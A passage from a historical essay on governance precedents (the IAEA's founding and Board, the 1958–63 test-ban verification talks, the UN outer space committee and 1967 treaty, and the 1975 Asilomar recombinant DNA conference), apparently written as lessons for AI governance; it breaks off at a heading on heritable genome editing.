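The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined the drafting group in February 1956, and the group, now twelve states, produced a nearly final statute in eight weeks. That autumn, 82 states met in New York to approve it. Amendments needed a two-thirds majority, and delegations had only eight working days to propose them, so the text changed little. The statute entered into force on 29 July 1957.

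The UN Atomic Energy Commission, which also had twelve members, had failed. The new group had two advantages: it started from an existing draft, and that draft did not require any member to give up a weapon.

### Technical help in return for safeguards

A state that joined the IAEA had few obligations beyond paying its share of the costs. It had to accept safeguards only if it took nuclear help through the agency or asked for them. For those projects, the agency could examine the design of a plant, require records and reports, and send inspectors with access "at all times to all places and data". It could also require a country to deposit with it any plutonium its reactors did not need. The countries that already had bombs did not need the agency's help, so it did not inspect them.

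India's delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, objected strongly to the safeguards. He argued that safeguards on natural uranium would favour countries with their own deposits, which could avoid inspection by not importing any. He also opposed applying safeguards to each later generation of material, starting with the plutonium made from the original fuel, because a country that accepted help once would never be free of inspectors. The rule on surplus plutonium, he argued, would let the agency's governing board, "23 gentlemen in Vienna", dominate the countries it helped. Several other developing countries compared the scheme to colonialism.

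Bhabha was right that the rules were unequal, but his alternative would have made them ineffective. If safeguards had applied only to the original fuel, a country could have put imported uranium through a reactor and kept the resulting plutonium without restrictions. France partly supported India because it resented American attempts to keep it from getting the bomb. The United States, Britain and Canada preserved most of the inspection powers. India won a phrase limiting safeguards to those relevant to each project, and the French and Swiss delegations found a compromise on plutonium.

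Thailand, apparently at American prompting, proposed that a state could also ask the agency to inspect any of its own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this naive because they could not imagine a government volunteering for it. The conference accepted the clause but did not bother to settle who would pay for such inspections. The clause later became a legal basis for safeguards under the 1968 non-proliferation treaty, and so for much of the IAEA's inspection work. That work makes the agency attractive to people who, as Hatz records, want a similar body for AI.

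The original bargain mattered much less than its drafters expected. Members of the US Congress wanted to choose who received American nuclear material, so the United States supplied countries directly and had signed 42 cooperation agreements by the end of 1959. The agency never became a bank for nuclear material and rarely acted as a broker. Fischer wrote in *Looking back* that Eisenhower had intended four main tasks for the agency, above all shrinking the American and Soviet stockpiles until neither side could launch a knockout blow. By 1957 it was unlikely to accomplish any of the four soon. The IAEA succeeded as an institution but failed at Eisenhower's main purpose. Its most important later work grew out of a clause that delegates had considered pointless.

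### The Board of Governors

The agency's inspections could affect every country's nuclear programme, so governments fought for places on its Board of Governors. India, despite its objections to safeguards, devised the formula that settled the dispute, which divided the world into eight regions. The five states most advanced in atomic technology received seats for as long as they kept that position, and so did the most advanced state in each region that the top five did not cover. Three more seats rotated among uranium producers and suppliers of technical help. The full membership elected another ten governors, which brought the total to 23.

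The statute does not name the countries, so seats can pass to new nuclear powers without an amendment. The formula also suited the twelve states that drafted it, because nine could expect permanent places and the other three to serve every second year. It does not distinguish civilian from military technology, so a country with only a weapons programme could in theory qualify. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Board now has 35 members, of whom 13 hold seats because of their nuclear capability and 22 are elected for two-year terms.

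The Board has unusual power over the agency's full membership, which meets each year as the General Conference. The conference can send back a budget but cannot change it, and had never sent one back by the time Fischer was writing.

| Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|
| The Board | Safeguards rules and agreements; who may inspect; whether a state has broken its agreement |
| The Board, with the General Conference's approval | The budget, new members, the suspension of a member, the choice of Director General |
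| The UN Security Council | Economic sanctions binding on all states, and military force |

When the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it can tell the state to comply and must report the matter to the Security Council, the General Assembly and all IAEA members. Fischer notes that the statute also allows the agency to impose certain sanctions of its own, so Wasil and colleagues slightly understate its authority when they write that it simply provides information and cannot act directly. But a country that buys its reactors elsewhere has little to fear from losing the agency's help. In Iran's case, an opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002, the IAEA confirmed violations, and the Security Council imposed the sanctions.

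The Soviet Union had proposed this reporting link, which preserved the veto that Baruch had tried to remove.

### Promotion against control

In 1956 officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission still faced the problem Molotov had raised, that nuclear technology sold for power stations could also help a country make bombs. The commission's official history calls the promotion and the control of atomic energy "contradictory", because success at one tended to damage the other. Officials also doubted that safeguards would work. One task force estimated that monitoring a single medium-sized chemical plant would take 40 full-time inspectors.

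John Hall, who ran the commission's international work, argued that the United States should not abandon Atoms for Peace. He thought other suppliers would take over the market and worry less about bombs. He was partly right. The Soviet Union exported reactors without requiring inspections, though it did make customers promise peaceful use and return the used fuel, which contains the plutonium. But Atoms for Peace had worsened the danger Hall cited in its defense, because it had helped start the competition between the two powers to win friends by supplying reactors.

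The initiative's overall effect is hard to judge, but Vermeer's view that it was mixed seems about right. Fischer adds that by the 1990s some 40 to 50 countries could have made a simple bomb, and that most refrained for political reasons. If so, the spread of know-how mattered less than Molotov feared, but restraint depended more on a country's good intentions than on inspections.

### The 1958 Conference of Experts

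Public alarm about radioactive fallout led to talks on nuclear testing. In 1954 an American hydrogen-bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one man died. For several years, according to Time's *Who called the Geneva test-ban conference?*, Eisenhower would discuss a test ban only as part of a larger disarmament package. By 1957 the American and Soviet governments were both looking for a more manageable agreement.

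As in 1946, the Americans wanted controls before a ban and the Soviets wanted the ban first. Eisenhower suggested that scientists should work out how to verify a ban before diplomats negotiated the rest. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied that a ban was a political question, but he agreed to the scientists' meeting in May 1958. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains that the Soviets thought the meeting was a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans thought it would determine whether a treaty was feasible.

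The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with scientists from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account the CIA later released, the Soviet delegation spent two days seeking a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. The Western scientists refused, and from then on the talks stayed almost entirely technical.

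Explosions in the air or the sea were fairly easy to catch, because they produce sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion may send out only seismic waves, as an earthquake does. The existing American system, according to Lay, in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, would almost certainly notice an underground explosion of 10 kilotons but could not tell that it was nuclear. (A kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15.)

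To tell explosions from earthquakes, the scientists relied on the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should rise first at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should drop first at some of them. The Western scientists wanted a clear reading from at least five stations. They calculated that this would take about 650 stations to identify one-kiloton explosions worldwide, while the Soviets proposed around 100.

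William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise: a detection network designed for five-kiloton explosions. The conference recommended 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about 30 specialists, and about ten ships. This network would identify at least 90 percent of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons as natural. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* cites the experts' estimate that the remaining 20 to 100 a year would need on-site inspection. Inspectors would search the area for fresh tunnels or mine shafts and might have to drill hundreds of feet for proof.

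The Soviets conceded a good deal despite their fear of spying, agreeing that Soviet planes with foreign observers on board could collect debris over their territory. But the conference did not settle who would order an inspection. The West wanted every unexplained event to qualify for inspection, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member.

The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower proposed starting formal negotiations on 31 October and pausing tests for a year. By asking the scientists only how to check compliance with a test ban, the governments had secured an agreement in seven weeks, after twelve years of disarmament talks had failed to produce one. But the evidence behind it was weak. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* points out that all the agreement's conclusions about underground tests depended on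 measurements from a single explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test in September 1957.

### The new data

The United States carried out several more underground tests in October 1958. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that James Fisk, who had led the American scientists in Geneva, told officials the new readings were much more reliable than the old ones. The new readings were also less encouraging, and in January 1959 the Americans told the Soviets that the Geneva network could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, rather than five.

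Then Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, suggested that a country could cheat by setting off its bomb in a very large underground cavity, which might weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. The Soviets asked why a government that sincerely wanted a treaty would pay people to find ways around it.

The scientists met again in late 1959 and quarrelled for weeks about instruments, statistics and which readings to count. They mainly disagreed about how strong a seismic signal an explosion of a given size produces. The Americans fitted their data with the formula M = 3.65 + log Y, where M is seismic magnitude and Y is explosive force in kilotons. The Soviets left out the smaller explosions and some of the readings, and got M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. The table compares these formulas with two that seismologists published decades later, which Richards and Zavales cite.

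| Formula | Magnitude at 1 kiloton | Magnitude at 20 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| American, 1959 | 3.65 | 4.95 |
| Soviet, 1959 | 4.20 | 5.07 |
| Nevada test site, published 1981 | 3.92 | 4.97 |
| Main Soviet test site, published 1992 | 4.45 | 5.43 |

The two sides nearly agreed about the strength of large explosions, but differed by about half a magnitude on small ones. This gap greatly changed the number of earthquakes at least as strong as a small explosion, because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. For a one-kiloton explosion, the American estimate was 25,000 such earthquakes a year, and the final Soviet estimate was 3,000.

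Barth finds that every scientist's position matched his nationality. He also finds no evidence in the records that the Soviets were insincere, or that the Americans had orders to disagree. Hans Bethe, a leading American supporter of a test ban, defended Latter's cavity theory even though it weakened the case for one. The data were sparse enough that honest scientists could interpret them differently, and each group presumably found its own government's interpretation easier to believe.

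Later evidence puts the correct formula for Nevada almost exactly halfway between the two. Signals from the main Soviet test site were stronger than even the Soviets had claimed. An American seismologist told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s the figure was known to be about zero. Richards and Zavales conclude that the Geneva network, which was never built, would have worked far better than its designers expected. No one could have proved that in 1959, and the Americans had some reason to be cautious about an agreement based on one test.

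### Counting inspections

In early 1960 the United States proposed banning all tests except underground ones below seismic magnitude 4.75, with about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviets accepted the threshold on the condition that smaller tests also stop for a time, but they later offered only three inspections. They saw inspectors as potential spies, while the Americans wanted enough visits to make cheating risky.

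The talks continued after a French test in 1960, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in August 1961 and the conference ended in January 1962. By August 1962, better data had led the Americans to expect only 10 to 15 unexplained events a year above the threshold in the Soviet Union, so they could ask for fewer inspections. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, President John Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections a year and Khrushchev offered two or three.

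Scientists from both blocs had met privately since 1957 at the unofficial Pugwash conferences. At the tenth, in London, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested putting sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", inside each country. The Soviet government adopted the idea and proposed that black boxes replace inspections altogether, but the Americans wanted both. In private talks that ended in January 1963, the United States thought seven stations might be enough, and the Soviets would allow three.

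Historians can trace the idea of unmanned stations, or "black boxes", from a Pugwash meeting to an official Soviet proposal, which is rare for an unofficial dialogue. An American government panel had already recommended such stations in 1959, so the scientists at Pugwash may have helped mainly by proposing them jointly, which let Moscow adopt the idea without accepting an American plan. The proposal did not lead to an agreement on inspections, and the treaty that followed did not use the stations.

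### The treaty of 1963

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, without insisting on a halt to underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished the text in ten days. Foreign ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. The treaty has five short articles. It has no inspection system because each side could detect the banned tests with its own equipment from outside the other's borders.

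Leaving out underground tests removed the dispute over inspections, but Khrushchev rejected two offers to do so before he agreed in 1963. Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric and ocean tests in April 1959, and the United States and Britain offered a draft very close to the final treaty in August 1962. The Cuban missile crisis probably changed Khrushchev's mind, along with rising fallout from the large test series of 1961 and 1962. The earlier drafts were still useful, because they gave the negotiators in Moscow a text to work from.

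The treaty ended most atmospheric testing but did little to slow the development of weapons. The American military supported it on condition that an extensive underground programme continued. Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week.

By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963. Better seismology in 1963 might have narrowed the argument over inspections, but it probably would not have secured a complete ban. The Soviets would still have had to admit some inspectors, and Kennedy appeared to lack the Senate votes for a complete ban even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections.

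## Outer space, from the first satellite to the 1967 treaty

Talks on outer space raised the same question that had held up the test ban, whether to settle one part of a military problem before the rest. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 on a rocket built to carry nuclear warheads. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission*, sent to New York in August 1958, argued that the United Nations could discuss peaceful uses of space separately and should not wait for a disarmament agreement.

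*The Partnership*, a NASA history reproduced by Apollo Explorer, explains that the Soviet government at first linked any ban on military uses of space to the closure of foreign military bases. This made strategic sense because a ban on military rockets alone would have deprived the Soviets of their best means of reaching American territory, while leaving American bombers at bases near Soviet territory.

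The United States also wanted to protect its secret plans for spy satellites. *The exclusive making of space law* (Van Eijk, 2025), a history based on 18 archives, recounts that in 1956 the UN's civil aviation agency suggested it might regulate space. Washington feared that the agency would "civilianise" space, so it persuaded the agency's president to drop the subject. After Sputnik, Washington could not keep space off every agenda, and it decided that a small UN committee with a narrow mandate would be easier to manage than an open debate.

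### Three years of argument over seats

On 13 December 1958 the General Assembly created a temporary Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space with 18 members. The Soviets had asked for as many seats for their side as for the Western one. The State Department told its delegation to keep opposing this, although a later department telegram shows that officials expected Moscow to accept nothing less.

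The Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia refused to attend the committee. According to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, the Soviets called it "one-sided", while India and the United Arab Republic (then a union of Egypt and Syria) stayed away because they thought it could do nothing useful without the Soviet Union.

The other 13 members met anyway, and the boycott left the Americans free to direct the work. They arrived in 1959 with a draft report, which a working group of Britain, France, Mexico and Japan approved within 12 days. Iran and Australia objected to the draft presenting its conclusions as the whole committee's, but the report still described what the committee had "unanimously recognised".

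In December 1959 the Assembly replaced this body with a permanent committee of 24, adding Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania, Austria and Lebanon. It added Chad, Morocco, Sierra Leone and Mongolia two years later. The table sorts the members using van Eijk's list of the "Western Twelve", the group the United States consulted privately.

| Committee | Western Twelve | Soviet Union and allies | Others | Total |
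|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc, 1958 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Permanent, 1959 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 24 |
| Enlarged, 1961 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 28 |

The Soviets never got parity, but the Western share of seats fell from two-thirds to half and then to 43 percent. From 1959 the Americans could no longer win a vote with their usual supporters alone. The Soviets couldn't either, so any contested vote would have depended on countries that neither power controlled.

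The rebalanced committee did not meet for almost two years because the two powers could not agree on its officers or on how it would make decisions. Its members' terms covered only 1960 and 1961, and it first met on 27 November 1961, five weeks before those terms ended. The officers were eventually an Austrian chairman, a Romanian vice-chairman and a Brazilian rapporteur, one from each column of the table.

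### Agreement without voting

The committee adopted its consensus rule in less than a minute. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the Second Meeting* (1962) shows the chairman, Franz Matsch, announcing on 19 March that, after informal consultations among members, the committee would aim to "reach agreement in its work without need for voting". He asked for objections and heard none.

The committee aimed to decide without voting, but members could still call a vote. A member who wanted to block something could threaten to do so, which would have broken the arrangement and probably stopped the committee's work. The United States and the Soviet Union could make that threat credibly. Neither lost much by letting the other have a veto, because the committee could only make recommendations. Baruch had fought the veto in 1946 because the atomic authority he proposed was supposed to punish states.

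Van Eijk argues persuasively that the rule mostly failed to protect small countries in the 1960s, though lawyers often praise it for doing so. The chairman treated silence as consent, so a government could object only if its delegate was present and prepared. The United States and the Soviet Union set the schedule together and sometimes moved meetings between New York and Geneva at a few weeks' notice. Chad's ambassador to the United States also represented his country on the space committee and both its subcommittees, and Chad missed the 1966 sessions, when the treaty was being negotiated. In 1964 the committee approved its annual report before it had been translated into French and Spanish, over the objections of France and Mexico.

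United Nations talks on cyber operations and autonomous weapons later adopted the same practice.

### From a satellite registry to a treaty

Talks on outer space moved roughly from technical cooperation to non-binding principles and then to a treaty, as people who recommend space as a model usually say, but the first two steps overlapped. The United Nations' *Resolution Adopted by the General Assembly* (1961), dated 20 December, included the principles that international law applies in space and that every state may explore and use space but none may claim any of it as territory.

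The same resolution asked the UN's weather and telecommunications agencies to plan for satellites. It also set up a public registry of launches, which served as a confidence-building measure by asking governments to disclose what they had launched. By 15 February 1962 the United States had registered 72 objects. The principle of free use mattered more to the Americans than the registry, because it supported their view that a satellite could pass over another country without permission.

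Starting with technical subjects was also partly a tactic. In 1962 the State Department told its delegates to put the scientific report first on the agenda and prolong discussion of it, to leave little time for law. The Soviets had just proposed a declaration of legal principles with two clauses unacceptable to Washington. One reserved all space activity for governments, which would have excluded American companies. The other condemned using satellites to spy on foreign countries.

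Both clauses were gone by the end of 1963. The Soviet Union had begun flying its own spy satellites in 1962, so it had less reason to condemn them. The two sides compromised on companies by letting private firms operate in space, but each state had to authorise and supervise its own firms and take responsibility for what they did.

Governments agreed quickly in 1963. The test ban treaty signed in August prohibited nuclear explosions in space, and in October the UN General Assembly called on all states not to put nuclear weapons into orbit. On 13 December it adopted a Declaration of Legal Principles, which added rules on liability for damage, ownership of spacecraft and the return of astronauts. The declaration was not binding, but it settled most of the later treaty's civilian content, and governments had three years to see whether they could accept its rules before agreeing to a binding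 treaty.

American and Soviet officials wrote the declaration during six months of private talks and agreed to oppose amendments from anyone else. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador, then assured the Assembly that it had been written "not by secret agreement reached behind closed doors".

The two governments worked out the treaty in a similar way in 1966, first negotiating with each other, then consulting their allies, and finally presenting the result to the committee. They argued mainly about access to each other's future stations on the Moon and about the closing clauses. India's delegate, Krishna Rao, wrote a complete draft, but historians have not found a copy. His Lebanese colleague had persuaded him not to submit it because it might upset the two powers' cooperation.

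On 8 December 1966, President William Tubman of Liberia proposed that all countries stop space experiments for about five years unless they had prior international approval. He did not know that the treaty was already finished. The White House announced it the same day, and *The New York Times* printed the text the next morning. The Assembly's First Committee received the text on 15 December and approved it the next day, and the full Assembly approved it on the 19th. The treaty opened for signature in January 1967 and took effect that October.

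Van Eijk argues that excluding poorer countries made this law possible. The archives show that the two powers controlled the drafting, although none of those archives is Soviet, so Moscow's reasoning comes mostly from American and British reports. They also show that India wanted space completely demilitarised, which both powers resisted, and wanted binding precautions against contamination of the Earth and other planets. The two powers cut environmental language from the 1963 declaration, but in 1966 American officials accepted a Soviet sentence on contamination, partly to reassure non-aligned countries and avoid anything stricter. India therefore had some influence even without a place in the private talks. More influence might have improved the environmental rules, but it would not have demilitarised space, because neither power would have signed such a treaty.

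### Did the treaty forbid only what nobody wanted?

Critics of the Outer Space Treaty often say that the two powers gave up only things they didn't want to do. The table compares the treaty's main military provisions with the two powers' interests at the time.

| Activity | Does the treaty ban it? | Interest of the two powers in the 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit | Yes | Low, since missiles on the ground were cheaper and easier to control |
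| Military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies | Yes | Low, though the US Army had studied a Moon base in 1959 |
| Territorial claims on the Moon | Yes | Each feared the other might get there first |
| Ballistic missiles that pass through space | No | High |
| Reconnaissance satellites | No | High |
| Satellites for military communications, navigation and weather | No | High |
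| Conventional weapons in orbit, and weapons against satellites | No | Moderate, and both were developing anti-satellite weapons |

The criticism is mostly right, because every activity that either military valued highly stayed legal. Van Eijk also cites a secret American policy document from 1962 in which legitimizing military intelligence from space was an explicit goal. The treaty's silence on spy satellites served that goal well.

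The rule on territory fits less well. In 1966 neither government knew who would reach the Moon first, and each would have disliked the other gaining a legal claim by planting a flag there. Each gave up its own possible claim to protect itself against its rival's. They could make that bargain only because the race was still undecided. After the American landing in 1969, the United States would have been giving up a claim that only it could use.

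The ban on weapons in orbit also came under some pressure. In the 1960s the Soviet Union tested a system that would send a warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it completed a circuit. The American government decided that this did not breach the treaty, because the weapon made less than a full orbit and the tests carried no nuclear warhead. So the Soviets wanted something close to what the treaty banned, but they stayed just outside the ban. The ban may have constrained them, or a partial orbit may have been all they needed.

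A ban that governments find easy to accept can later forbid something one of them wants. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which Russia denied. Putting such a weapon into orbit would plainly violate the 1967 treaty. But the treaty has no system for inspecting satellites, so other countries would have to rely on their own intelligence to discover a breach.

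### What stalled afterwards

The committee produced three more treaties that were widely accepted, on the rescue of astronauts, liability for damage and the registration of spacecraft. Its last treaty, the Moon Agreement of 1979, declared the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and required states to set up an international system to govern mining once it became feasible. Fewer than 20 states have joined, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Unlike the 1967 treaty, it called for the countries most likely to reach the Moon to share a benefit that few others could obtain without them. In 2020 the United States instead began collecting signatures for the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles that permits mining.

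The committee has grown to 104 members, according to UNOOSA's *Members of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space*. It still decides by consensus, even on recommendations that nobody can enforce, according to SpaceQ's *The final session of the 61st meeting of the United Nations Committee*. Most space law already existed by 1974, when the committee was enlarged for the first time since 1961. But the larger committee still agreed on the Moon Agreement, so growth seems a poor explanation for the end of treaty-making. The obstacle came later, when governments had to decide whether to join.

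Talks on weapons in space have produced less. The United States decided in 1958 to discuss disarmament elsewhere, which helped the committee get started but left the harder subject to bodies that have made little progress. When other countries tried to bring disarmament into the committee in the 1980s, American officials discussed leaving the committee, according to *How the U.N. Is Off Course in Outer Space*, a critical account from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

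The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which also works by consensus, took up the prevention of an arms race in space in the 1980s and has never agreed on a treaty. Russia and China proposed one in 2008 that would ban placing any weapon in space. The United States objected that nobody could verify compliance and that the treaty would still allow countries to build and stockpile missiles that attack satellites from the ground. A UN working group on threatening behaviour in space ended in 2023 without an agreed report. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the 1967 treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

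In 2025 another UN working group began meeting, with a mandate until 2028. It combines two rival approaches. Russia and China want a binding ban on weapons in space, while the United States and its allies have preferred norms of behaviour, such as not destroying satellites in tests that scatter debris. Unlike the military Moon bases that the 1967 treaty banned, many of the systems under discussion already exist. Some also have peaceful uses, since a satellite built to repair another can also disable it.

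## Scientists' meetings on recombinant DNA, genome editing and mirror life

Governments decided when the talks on atomic energy, nuclear tests and outer space would begin and who could attend. In biology, scientists have made those decisions themselves several times. They could stop their own experiments without waiting for a treaty, but they had no authority over colleagues who disagreed.

### The pause of 1974

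Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning an experiment to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that a younger biologist, Robert Pollack, heard about the plan from Berg's student and telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and put off that part of the experiment.

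By 1973 many laboratories faced the same question, because a newly isolated enzyme that cut DNA, leaving sticky ends, had made it much easier to join pieces from different organisms. Biologists at a conference that June voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the academy asked Berg to lead the work.

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signers admitted that they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

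The 11 signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had done much of the early work with the technique and stood to lose more than most from a pause. The signers also called for an international meeting early the next year to decide how the work could continue, which gave colleagues reason to expect a short pause.

### The Asilomar conference

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. Fredrickson writes that participants came from 12 foreign countries and that only 16 journalists were invited. The organisers chose people for their expertise and did not ask governments to send representatives. They let the journalists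 attend the sessions on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended.

For most of three days, specialists gave each other technical talks. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, did the most to move them towards a decision. He asked whether anyone believed the work carried no hazard, then led a session on "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory. This gave the participants an alternative to banning the experiments or accepting the full risk. Several virus specialists worked late that night and had designed a safer virus on paper by morning.

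On the third evening a panel of lawyers spoke. One described how an injured laboratory worker might sue, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over the rules. Another, Alexander Capron, recalled their message in an interview with Michigan Public (2025): if the scientists did not take the lead, other people "would step in" who knew and cared less about the research. Fredrickson thinks that evening strengthened the scientists' resolve to agree on something.

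The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and in the morning the participants voted on parts of it by a show of hands. Nearly everyone agreed that work should resume with safeguards. Four or five people voted against the statement as a whole. They included Cohen, who objected that he had not seen the final wording, and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who wanted fewer restrictions. Both had signed the 1974 letter. Under the UN space committee's consensus rule, either could have blocked the statement.

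The conference agreed on safety rules without debating how to check that laboratories followed them. The participants never discussed the fifth section of the draft, and the organisers left it out of the published version. The organisers sent the academy a separate outline of possible ways to monitor compliance.

### Matching precautions to estimated risk

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of containment, based on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

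| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joins DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Makes a new combination that should not be more harmful than the original organisms | No sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth, access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
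| Moderate | Uses DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the room, weakened host organisms |
| High | Could produce an organism that does severe harm | Airlocks, showers, treated exhaust air, thoroughly tested host organisms |

A few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, were not in the table because the participants thought no available facility could contain them.

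The drafters admitted that their estimates were rough. They wanted strict precautions at the beginning, annual meetings to reassess the risks, and the precautions tightened or relaxed as evidence came in. This is close to Collingridge's recommendation for young technologies, which was to make decisions that people can correct later.

The statement had no legal force, but on 28 February, the day after the conference, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, adopted the draft as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. According to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025), every institution with NIH funding had to comply, and private companies without it chose to do so. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian,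 2025) credits the European Molecular Biology Organization with an important part in the guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic.

The NIH did not relax the rules substantially until the end of 1978. By then, scientists at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of gut bacterium was very unlikely to become dangerous. Meanwhile, public opposition had grown. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Ann Arbor, Michigan, fought over whether to allow the work in their towns, and members of Congress drafted bills, but none passed. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local regulation in the Boston area eventually helped the biotechnology industry to operate there. Presumably it helped because companies knew what their neighbours would accept.

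### What the organisers left out

The participants at Asilomar mostly discussed accidents. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), wrote that the organisers had excluded human genetic engineering and possible abuses of the research, and that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist who attended, made a similar complaint within the year, according to Inf'OGM (2025), another campaigning outlet. The activist group Science for the People sent the conference an open letter asking for public participation and a longer pause, but the participants did not formally discuss it.

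The omissions helped the participants to agree. They had three and a half days and barely settled which safety precautions different experiments needed. They would not have had time to finish a debate about genetically altering human beings as well. But the people they left out still held their views afterwards, and their exclusion probably caused some of the later anger in towns and in Congress.

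Leaving out weapons is harder to defend. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that people thought the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had largely settled the matter. But the Soviet Union had just begun a large secret weapons programme. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that the friendly members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. At the end of the conference, their spokesman told the other attendees that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

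Berg largely chose the participants himself. As *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* points out, they did not include Matthew Meselson, a bacterial geneticist and expert on biological warfare who had helped persuade President Nixon to end the American biological weapons programme. Inviting him might have made the other participants ask what a military laboratory could do with their techniques, though it would not have exposed the Soviet programme, whose scientists had every reason to hide it.

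The agenda also left out financial interests. A few weeks before the conference, Berg discovered that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on an essential gene-splicing technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out in time, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

### How people judge Asilomar now

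Imperiale and Casadevall, both microbiologists, call Asilomar and the guidelines that followed "a remarkable success story", but also say that the scientists of 1975 greatly overstated the danger. These judgements are in some tension, because if the danger was small, the absence of disasters is weak evidence that the precautions worked. The clearest evidence of an effect is that Berg and others postponed experiments they had planned, and that laboratories bought equipment and changed their habits. It is unknown whether this prevented any illness.

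Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that scientists came away from the 1975 Asilomar meeting believing they should govern themselves, and that this belief is its lasting legacy and matters more than any of the particular rules. This is a fair warning to anyone who wants another "Asilomar" for a new technology, because the scientists' self-government in 1975 depended heavily on a government agency, which adopted their text the next day.

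In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The organisers invited social scientists, artists, activists, Indigenous participants and young researchers, as well as people from China and poorer countries, which had sent nobody to the original meeting. Even so, a group of civil society organisations, scientists and academics disputed the meeting's right to propose policy, according to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025).

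The 2025 participants published 27 "entreaties" rather than a common statement. Each needed support from only 10 percent of those attending, or about 30 people. One condemned biological weapons, the subject missing in 1975. Cobb, who took part, thinks the meeting was far more ambitious than the original and inevitably fell short. The range of topics was probably as much a reason for this as the range of people. In 1975, participants faced a single practical question that they could settle by voting, and people were waiting for the answer before they could go back to work.

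### Heritable genome editing

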